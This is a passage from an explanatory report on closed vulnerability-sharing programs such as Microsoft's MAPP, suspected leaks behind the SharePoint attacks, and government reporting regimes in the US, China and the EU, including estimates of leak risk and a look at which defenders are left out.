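Later leaks are only suspected. In 2021 Microsoft suspected at least two other Chinese members of leaking details of flaws in its Exchange email servers before a worldwide hacking campaign. In 2025 it investigated whether a leak had helped attackers break into SharePoint, its software for sharing documents. The dates come mostly from BornCity's *Microsoft investigates whether SharePoint 0-day was leaked to hackers in advance* (2025).

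| Date in 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|
| May | A researcher broke into a SharePoint server at a contest in Berlin; the details stayed private |
| June 24, July 3 and July 7 | Microsoft notified MAPP members of the flaws |
| July 7 | Microsoft first saw attempts to exploit them |
| July 8 | Microsoft released a patch |
| From about July 18 | Security companies saw waves of attacks |

A leak would explain why attacks began before the patch, but so would independent discovery, since the contest had shown everyone two months earlier that such a break-in was possible. The later waves can be explained without either. *Microsoft probing if Chinese hackers learned SharePoint flaws through alert* (Babu, 2025) reports that the July patch did not completely fix the problem, and attackers could have studied the patch to find what it had missed.

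Attackers breached more than 400 companies and government agencies, including the one that maintains US nuclear weapons. Microsoft blamed hackers backed by the Chinese state. According to Claims Journal's *Microsoft Curbs Early Access for Chinese Firms to Notifications About Cybersecurity Flaws* (2025), the company would not discuss the results of its leak investigation and said only that it had several theories. It stopped sending demonstration code to members in countries that require companies to report flaws to the government. That was a sensible precaution, but it doesn't prove that a member leaked. A researcher at ETH Zurich thought the attention on China's hacking had probably put pressure on Microsoft to act.

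### How often do closed catalogs leak?

Nobody can calculate a leak rate from these cases. Menn knew of only two breaches of a large software company's flaw database by 2017, and one of those became public because former employees talked. As a guess, suppose 50 companies had kept such databases for ten years. Two breaches in 500 company-years would be a rate of 0.4% a year. If only one breach in five comes to light, which is also a guess, the true rate would be 2% a year, and each company would have an 18% chance of at least one breach in ten years.

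The count leaves out thefts that nobody noticed, and the Mozilla attacker went unnoticed for at least nine months. It also leaves out attempts that good security stopped, so it can't show how well any precaution works. The average harm is probably biased upward, because a theft that leads to a worldwide attack is more likely to be reported than one that leads to nothing.

All of these catalogs contained software flaws, so after the theft Mozilla and Microsoft could make the stolen entries nearly useless by fixing their products. A laboratory could not do the same for a stolen list of working toxins, so it should be more concerned about even a low leak rate.

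### When governments collect the flaws

Three governments have rules that gather reports of flaws in one place.

| Rules | Who must report | What they report | First deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Vulnerabilities Equities Process | Government agencies | Unpublished flaws they find | As soon as possible |
| China's 2021 law | Companies and security researchers | Any flaw they identify | 48 hours |
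| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Manufacturers | Flaws attackers are already using, and severe incidents | 24 hours |

Under the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, the US government decides whether to tell a software maker about a flaw or keep it secret for spying and attack. Officials developed the process in 2008 and 2009, but the public saw a redacted version only in 2016, after the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, requested it under freedom-of-information law. The government published a fuller charter in November 2017, after the Shadow Brokers affair.

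Under that charter, an agency that finds a flaw sends a description and a recommendation to a secretariat run by the NSA. The secretariat tells the other agencies within one business day, and interested agencies then have five more business days to agree or object. If they cannot settle a dispute, a board drawn from ten departments and agencies votes. After a decision to disclose, the software maker should hear within about a week. Critics object that nondisclosure agreements can keep flaws out of the process, that the NSA gets special treatment, and that disclosure is not firmly the default.

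EternalBlue shows that such a board has to weigh the risk of theft as well as rediscovery. Even if an agency is right that nobody else will find a flaw soon, someone may steal the details of the flaw and the exploit the agency has built. The longer it keeps the flaw secret, the more theft risk it accepts on behalf of people who don't know they are exposed.

China's rule covers far more, since companies and researchers must report every flaw they find to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, whether or not a patch exists. Microsoft evidently feared that the rule also applies to what a Chinese company learns from a foreign partner. Critics worry that the ministry could pass reports to state hackers before software makers can issue patches. The rule would make that easy, but the suspicions about Exchange and SharePoint do not prove that it has happened.

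The EU's reporting duty began on September 11, 2026. A manufacturer that has reliable evidence of a malicious attack through its product must send an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notice within 72. It sends both to a national response team through a platform run by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. That team passes them to teams in other member states where the product is available. Organizations that look after open-source software will have similar duties from December 2027.

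Experts warned against this in October 2023, when the law was still a proposal. Their letter, R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter Urging Reconsideration of the Vulnerability Disclosure Requirements* (2023), predicted that dozens of agencies would share a live database of unpatched flaws, which spies could misuse and thieves would want. Even knowing that a flaw exists can be enough for a skilled person to reconstruct it. EFF, which joined the letter's 56 signatories, feared that governments would add the flaws to their own arsenals.

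Hans de Vries, ENISA's operations chief, gave the EU's reply in The Record's *EU cyber agency will not create active vulnerability database*. He largely accepted the danger and said that ENISA would build a system for passing on warnings, without "a huge database that can be hacked afterwards."

The finished system is somewhere between the two descriptions. ENISA's *Frequently Asked Questions*, updated in October 2026, explains that a company's representatives can add to earlier reports, so the platform keeps reports for some time. Each company can have up to 21 representatives, and any of them can read everything it has submitted. They must log in with a second proof of identity, which would probably have stopped the person who entered Bugzilla with a reused password.

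The signatories got part of what they asked for. They wanted to exempt flaws exploited only in good-faith research, and the reporting duty applies only when a malicious actor has used the flaw. They also wanted reports to wait until a fix was public, but the 24-hour deadline doesn't allow that. The European Commission's *Terms and conditions for applying cybersecurity-related grounds* (2026) lets a national team delay passing on a report in exceptional cases, such as after a security incident on the platform itself. But the first team still receives the report, so the delay doesn't prevent that team's own government from misusing it.

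A central store adds to the existing risk because the manufacturers keep their own copies. Suppose 20 manufacturers each have five unfixed flaws to report, and each has a 2% chance a year of losing its list. Thieves then get an average of

100 × 0.02 = 2 flaws a year

Suppose manufacturers hold 100 flaws in total, and each manufacturer has a 2% chance a year of a breach that exposes all the flaws it holds. An average of 2 flaws would then be exposed each year. If the manufacturers copy all 100 flaws to a platform that also has a 2% chance of a breach, the average roughly doubles to 4, and a single theft can expose all of them at once. If the platform's chance of a breach is 0.2%, it adds only 0.2 flaws a year to the average. The platform therefore has to be much more secure than a typical manufacturer before the extra risk becomes small.

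The EU's reporting duty is easier to defend than China's, which collects flaws that perhaps no attacker has found. Each flaw in the EU's reports is already known to at least one attacker, and a warning can help other countries detect attacks under way.

### Who is refused?

Microsoft gives early notice only to organizations that provide commercial security products or services and write their own protections. It excludes companies that sell tools for testing or breaking into networks, and those whose products detect attacks but don't block them. Emergency response teams can join a related program, but it doesn't offer the same early notice. A university group or volunteer project with no commercial product would not qualify for early notice.

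Members also get different amounts of notice before a patch. The most trusted can get the details five days ahead, while a company under a mandatory reporting law gets only general information, without demonstration code, six hours ahead. Suppose a company needs 24 hours to write and test a rule that blocks attacks on a new flaw. It would finish four days before the patch with five days' notice, but 18 hours after the patch with six hours' notice. In the second case, attackers who can build an exploit within half an hour of the patch would have 17.5 hours to use it on customers who have not yet updated. Those customers would be exposed because of the reporting law, even if their security company had never leaked anything.

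Other closed arrangements also shut out defenders. The Frontier Model Forum's agreement on sharing jailbreaks covers only its members. ENISA's platform sends warnings to response teams in the EU, so a hospital in Kenya with the same equipment has to wait for the manufacturer or some other source. When the US government barred foreign nationals from Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it excluded defenders in every other country along with any attackers.

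These examples show how the rules exclude people, but how much harm this does is harder to establish. Microsoft's rules don't include the number of applicants refused, and people who know they don't qualify may never apply. The closest evidence of harm is WildTeaming's finding that models trained on open data were easier to jailbreak, though the companies with private data probably also had more money and staff.

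The harm from exclusion depends heavily on how long it lasts. A security company outside MAPP is behind for a few days each month, until the patch is available to everyone. A small AI developer that can't get a closed set of jailbreak prompts may never see it, and its users keep relying on a model that nobody has tested against those attacks.
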